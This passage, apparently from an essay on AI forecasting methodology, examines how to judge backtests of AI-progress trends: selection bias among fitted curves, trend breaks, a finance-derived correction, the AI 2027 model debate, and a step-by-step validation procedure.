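Companies publish prices even for models whose training compute they keep secret, so one could try to estimate algorithmic efficiency from the falling price of a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly 5x to 10x a year for frontier models. The rate ranged from about 1.7x a year for the weakest models to almost 32x for high-performing ones.

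These prices are for running a model, and they also depend on hardware costs and profit margins. Suppose the price of a benchmark score falls 8-fold in a year. If chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and competition halves prices by cutting margins, better methods account for the remaining factor of 8 / (1.35 × 2) ≈ 3. The study made a similar adjustment by looking only at open models, where competition should keep margins low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Its estimate of efficiency growth was also about 3x a year.

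*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with the 3x from Ho and colleagues and a guess of 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The two studies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because one estimates the cost of running models and the other estimates the compute needed to train them.

Running costs and training compute can move in opposite directions. The MIRI researcher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later and performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to run on the benchmarks, because its price per token (a word or piece of a word) was similar and it used many more tokens in its answers. A forecaster who measured the efficiency trend by price would have counted this pair as a decline in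 efficiency.

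## What a successful backtest can and cannot show

Suppose a trend model has predicted several years of held-out data with small errors. To conclude that it will predict the next few years about as well, a forecaster needs three premises:

1. The model predicted the held-out data.
2. The forecaster did not choose the model because it predicted them.
3. The future will resemble the held-out period.

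The backtest provides evidence only for the first. The second depends on how the forecaster worked, and the third on events that haven't happened yet.

### Did the model predict the held-out data?

A small error means little until the forecaster compares it with the error of a naive baseline, a forecast that takes no skill to make. In the earlier check of METR's time horizons, for example, the two fitted lines missed the next two results by 0.66 and 0.50 doublings. A baseline that starts from GPT-5's measured value and applies METR's original seven-month doubling time, with no new fitting, missed by 0.62. On two results, neither fitted line clearly beat this baseline.

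The measured error is also uncertain. If ten held-out errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the 95% interval for the true typical error runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured RMSE. With three errors, the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the RMSE. An RMSE of 0.2 orders of magnitude on three points could therefore come from a model that typically misses by a factor of 1.3 or by a factor of more than 5. Forecasts from neighbouring origins cover overlapping periods, so ten of them may contain no more information than three independent ones.

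### Was the model chosen because it did well?

If a forecaster tries several curves and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, that error will, on average, understate the curve's error on new data. Suppose eight curves are equally good, and each misses each of ten held-out points by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The sum of squared errors for one curve averages 10σ², but the smallest of eight independent sums averages 4.7σ². The selected curve therefore appears to have an RMSE of about 0.68σ, but its RMSE on new data will be σ.

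Curves fitted to the same series don't have independent errors, because one unusually strong AI model makes all their forecasts too low. This reduces the winning curve's apparent advantage, as the table shows. Each RMSE is the square root of the expected mean squared error, in units of σ. The last two rows are approximate.

| Correlation between the curves' errors | Winner's apparent RMSE | RMSE of the other seven | Winner's apparent advantage |
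|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 11% |

In every row the true advantage is zero, and the winner has a one in eight chance of winning again on ten new points.

A forecaster who combines eight curves with three start dates, two error measures and two horizons has 96 results to choose from. If all 96 were independent and equally good, the best-scoring one would show about half its true error. This can happen without anyone cheating, because forecasters drop curves that look odd and readers see only those that remain. Curves designed after the event, such as separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, raise the same concern even if the forecaster tries only a few.

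One remedy is to choose the curve on the earlier part of the held-out data and score it once on the later part. If there are ten held-out points, that might leave five for the final score, and the 95% interval for the true error would widen to between 0.6 and 2.5 times the measured value. Another remedy is to average all the curves instead of picking one.

### A correction borrowed from finance

Investors face the same problem, because a trader can test hundreds of strategies on past prices and present only the best. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, adapts finance's corrections to AI forecasts. It starts from the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of its returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio estimates how confident an investor can be that a strategy is better than the luckiest of N worthless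 ones.

Saks illustrates his method with an invented forecast that some capability will arrive in 2031, with an interval from 2028 to 2034. The model scores 2.5 on his equivalent of the Sharpe ratio, and he assumes that the forecaster tried 40 models. The best of 40 models with no predictive skill would score 2.19 on average by chance. The deflated ratio is 0.694, and its shortfall from 1 widens the interval by 31%, so that it runs from 2028 to late 2035. A further adjustment for regulatory delays, unrelated to overfitting, brings the total widening to 56%.

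Before calculating any results, Saks recorded a prediction that the correction would widen an interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The interval was for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that AI could do the work of AI researchers by 2027. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks reports the failure and blames his own expectation, not the method. In his worked example, the interval grows by a factor of 2 minus the deflated ratio. If he uses the same rule throughout, the correction can at most double an interval, so a factor of 2.3 was impossible. In any case, he was predicting the output of a formula. Testing the method would require checking whether the widened intervals contain the right share of outcomes.

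The finance formula assumes that returns are independent and come from a stationary process, and Saks acknowledges that AI progress meets neither condition. He also has to construct the performance score, because a capability forecast has no returns. The formula also requires N, the number of models tried, which forecasters rarely disclose. In his example N is 40, the geometric mean of a low estimate of 8 and a high estimate of 200. The best of 8 worthless models would score about 1.5 by chance, and the best of 200 about 2.8, so a score of 2.5 is better than chance if N is 8 but not if N is 200. Saks calls the combined method speculative until it can be tested against real outcomes. Even if N were known exactly, correcting for the number of models tried would not account for a later break in the trend.

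### Will the future resemble the held-out period?

Each break in a series is only one observation about breaks, however many data points the series has. The table shows how little a forecaster can learn about breaks from 15 years of data. It assumes that breaks occur at random at a constant average rate and that the forecaster has identified all of them.

| Breaks in 15 years | Estimated chance of a break in the next five years | 95% interval |
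|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 71% |
| 1 | 28% | 1% to 84% |
| 2 | 49% | 8% to 91% |

Monthly data can make breaks easier to find, but the intervals in the table would stay the same. Estimating the break rate to within a factor of two either way takes about eight breaks. At two breaks every 15 years, that would take 60 years of data.

A forecaster can still widen the error interval to allow for breaks. Suppose that λ breaks occur per year on average, and that each changes the growth rate by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of δ. A break u years after the forecast origin affects growth for the remaining τ − u years. Adding up the squared effects over all possible dates gives λδ²τ³/3. Combined with the error formula for a random walk with drift, where K is the volatility and m the number of past changes, the expected squared error is

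K² × (τ + τ²/m) + λδ²τ³/3

With K = 0.2, m = 10, δ = 0.3 and one break per decade (λ = 0.1), allowing for breaks hardly changes a one-year forecast. It raises the typical error from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 6.6 at five years, and from a factor of 8 to a factor of 89 at ten years. If the break rate is estimated from one break in ten years of data, the 95% interval for that rate implies a typical five-year error anywhere from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 35.

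### Where else evidence about breaks could come from

Forecasters can pool breaks across technologies, as Farmer and Lafond in effect did when they pooled forecast errors. This gives them dozens of breaks to work from instead of one or two, but AI trends may break more or less often than the others in the pool. Suppose other technologies had 10 breaks in 200 years of combined data, and an AI trend had two in 15 years. The chance of a break in the AI trend in the next five years is 24% if all the data count equally, 49% if only the AI trend counts, and 35% if the other technologies get a tenth of their full weight. The forecaster has to choose the weight by judgment, because two breaks are too few to tell how similar AI is to the other technologies.

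Forecasters can also hold out a whole regime by fitting the trend only to data from before a known break and scoring it on the data between that break and the next. In the invented series whose growth doubled after year 8, this gives an RMSE of 1.08, compared with 0.51 or less in the sequential one-year tests. The fitted line will almost certainly fail such a test, so the test is useful mainly for judging the forecaster's whole procedure, including the rule for dropping old data and the stated error interval. If a 90% interval calculated before the break contains few of the outcomes after it, the interval is too narrow for forecasts that may cross a break.

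Holding out a regime provides only one test per break, and analysts usually learn the dates of breaks afterwards. Analysts also choose the worst periods on purpose, so the result is a stress test rather than an estimate of average error.

A third approach is to make forecasts conditional on named causes. Sarma and colleagues recommend this mainly because decision-makers want to know how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment, but it also makes forecasts easier to test. Suppose a forecaster predicts that training compute will grow 4x to 5x a year as long as developers' spending on compute grows at least 3x. If spending grows more slowly than that, the forecast doesn't apply. If spending grows fast enough but training compute doesn't grow as predicted, the assumed link between them was wrong. The forecaster still has to estimate how likely the condition is,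 and can only name causes that somebody has thought of.

Finally, forecasters can publish dated forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Nobody can choose a curve to fit outcomes that haven't happened yet, although people can still publicize their successes and forget their failures. A public register of all forecasts would prevent that. Sarma and colleagues also want institutions independent of the AI companies to compare influential models' predictions with outcomes.

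The drawback is having to wait for enough independent outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only half the outcomes. A test at the 5% level has a 62% chance of detecting this with ten independent forecasts and an 87% chance with 20. Ten forecasts of AI trends that fall due in the same year are not independent, because one change in funding or methods could affect all of them.

### Mechanisms that past data cannot test

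Some forecasts rely on mechanisms that have barely begun to operate. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 forecast predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineers at an AI company do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubling in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all future doublings is then

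4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

In a long critique of the model, a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that its 45-month limit would be the same if the time horizon had started at 15 nanoseconds. The model matched past time horizons poorly when run backwards. It also implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. He argued that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has strong theoretical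 support or matches past data well, and that this one met neither condition.

The forecasters replied that the poor match came largely from a bug. After they fixed it, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better. They called this partly luck, because they hadn't run the test before publishing. The fix delayed the median date by nine months. With other fixes and improvements, Eli Lifland's median for this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

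They defended superexponential growth on theoretical grounds and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. Long projects also depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. On the 15-nanosecond starting point, they argued that a lower start should come with a longer initial doubling time, which would delay the whole curve. They also argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

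Before the forecasters published this full reply, titotal had pointed out to them that under the model's median assumptions, time horizons would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. He saw no plausible cause for such growth, since developers could not add much computing power or data in that time. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to differing views on how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal is too strict in several places.

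Testing the model on the past was worthwhile because it exposed an error that changed the forecast. The corrected model matches the past better, but this is weak evidence for superexponential growth, since other curves fit the same few points. The forecasters have a good reason to include mechanisms they expect to matter, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect. But the 10% reduction per doubling was a judgment, and the original model gave it no range of uncertainty. Publishing the forecast with and without such a mechanism would show readers how much of the result depends on it.

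### Tasks with no trend to extend

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, there may be no useful past scores to fit. Erdil (2025) argues in the Epoch AI article *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but misleads people about the rest. In an influential 2013 economics paper, for example, Frey and Osborne expected automation to depend on programmers' ability to write explicit rules for a task. Deep learning then produced systems that perform many tasks without such rules. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, which are now among AI's main uses.

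For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, and AI developers already use more than that to train a model. He concludes that developers lack a good enough algorithm. He assumes that the total compute needed to find one lies between what developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ FLOP, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If cumulative compute use rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of these 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

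Erdil is right that a benchmark on which every model scores zero has no slope to extend. His evidence against extrapolation is weaker, because he chose examples that failed, and several were predictions about kinds of task rather than fitted trends. His alternative is also harder to test than a trend line, because the 20% follows from the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which cannot be checked against past data. A backtest therefore supports claims only about tasks on which AI has made measurable progress, and extending them to other tasks requires a separate argument.

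### A procedure for testing a new trend

1. Define the quantity, the data source and version, the systems that count, and the horizon of the forecast that the test is meant to support.
2. List known changes in training methods, budgets and measurement, with their dates. Use evidence from outside the series, so that a bend in the chart doesn't determine the list.
3. Choose two or three curves, the data windows, the forecast origins and the error measure before calculating any results. Record everything tried later.
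4. Add a naive baseline, such as the latest value extended at the average growth rate of the previous five years.
5. Reserve the last stretch of data. On the rest, run a sequential holdout at the chosen horizon, using the data vintage available at each origin.
6. Choose a curve from those results, or average the curves, and score it once on the reserved data. Use the baseline instead if the curve doesn't clearly beat it.
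7. Hold out each regime after the first in turn, fitting only on earlier data. Count how many outcomes fall inside the error interval that the procedure would have given.
8. Calculate the error interval with the formula above, which allows for breaks, using a low, a middle and a high break rate. Report all three results, and widen the interval further if it failed in step 7.
9. State the conditions on which the forecast depends. If it includes a mechanism that past data cannot test, give the forecast with and without it.
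10. Publish the forecast with its date, its interval and the rule for scoring it. Score it when it falls due, alongside the baseline, and publish the result even if the forecast failed.
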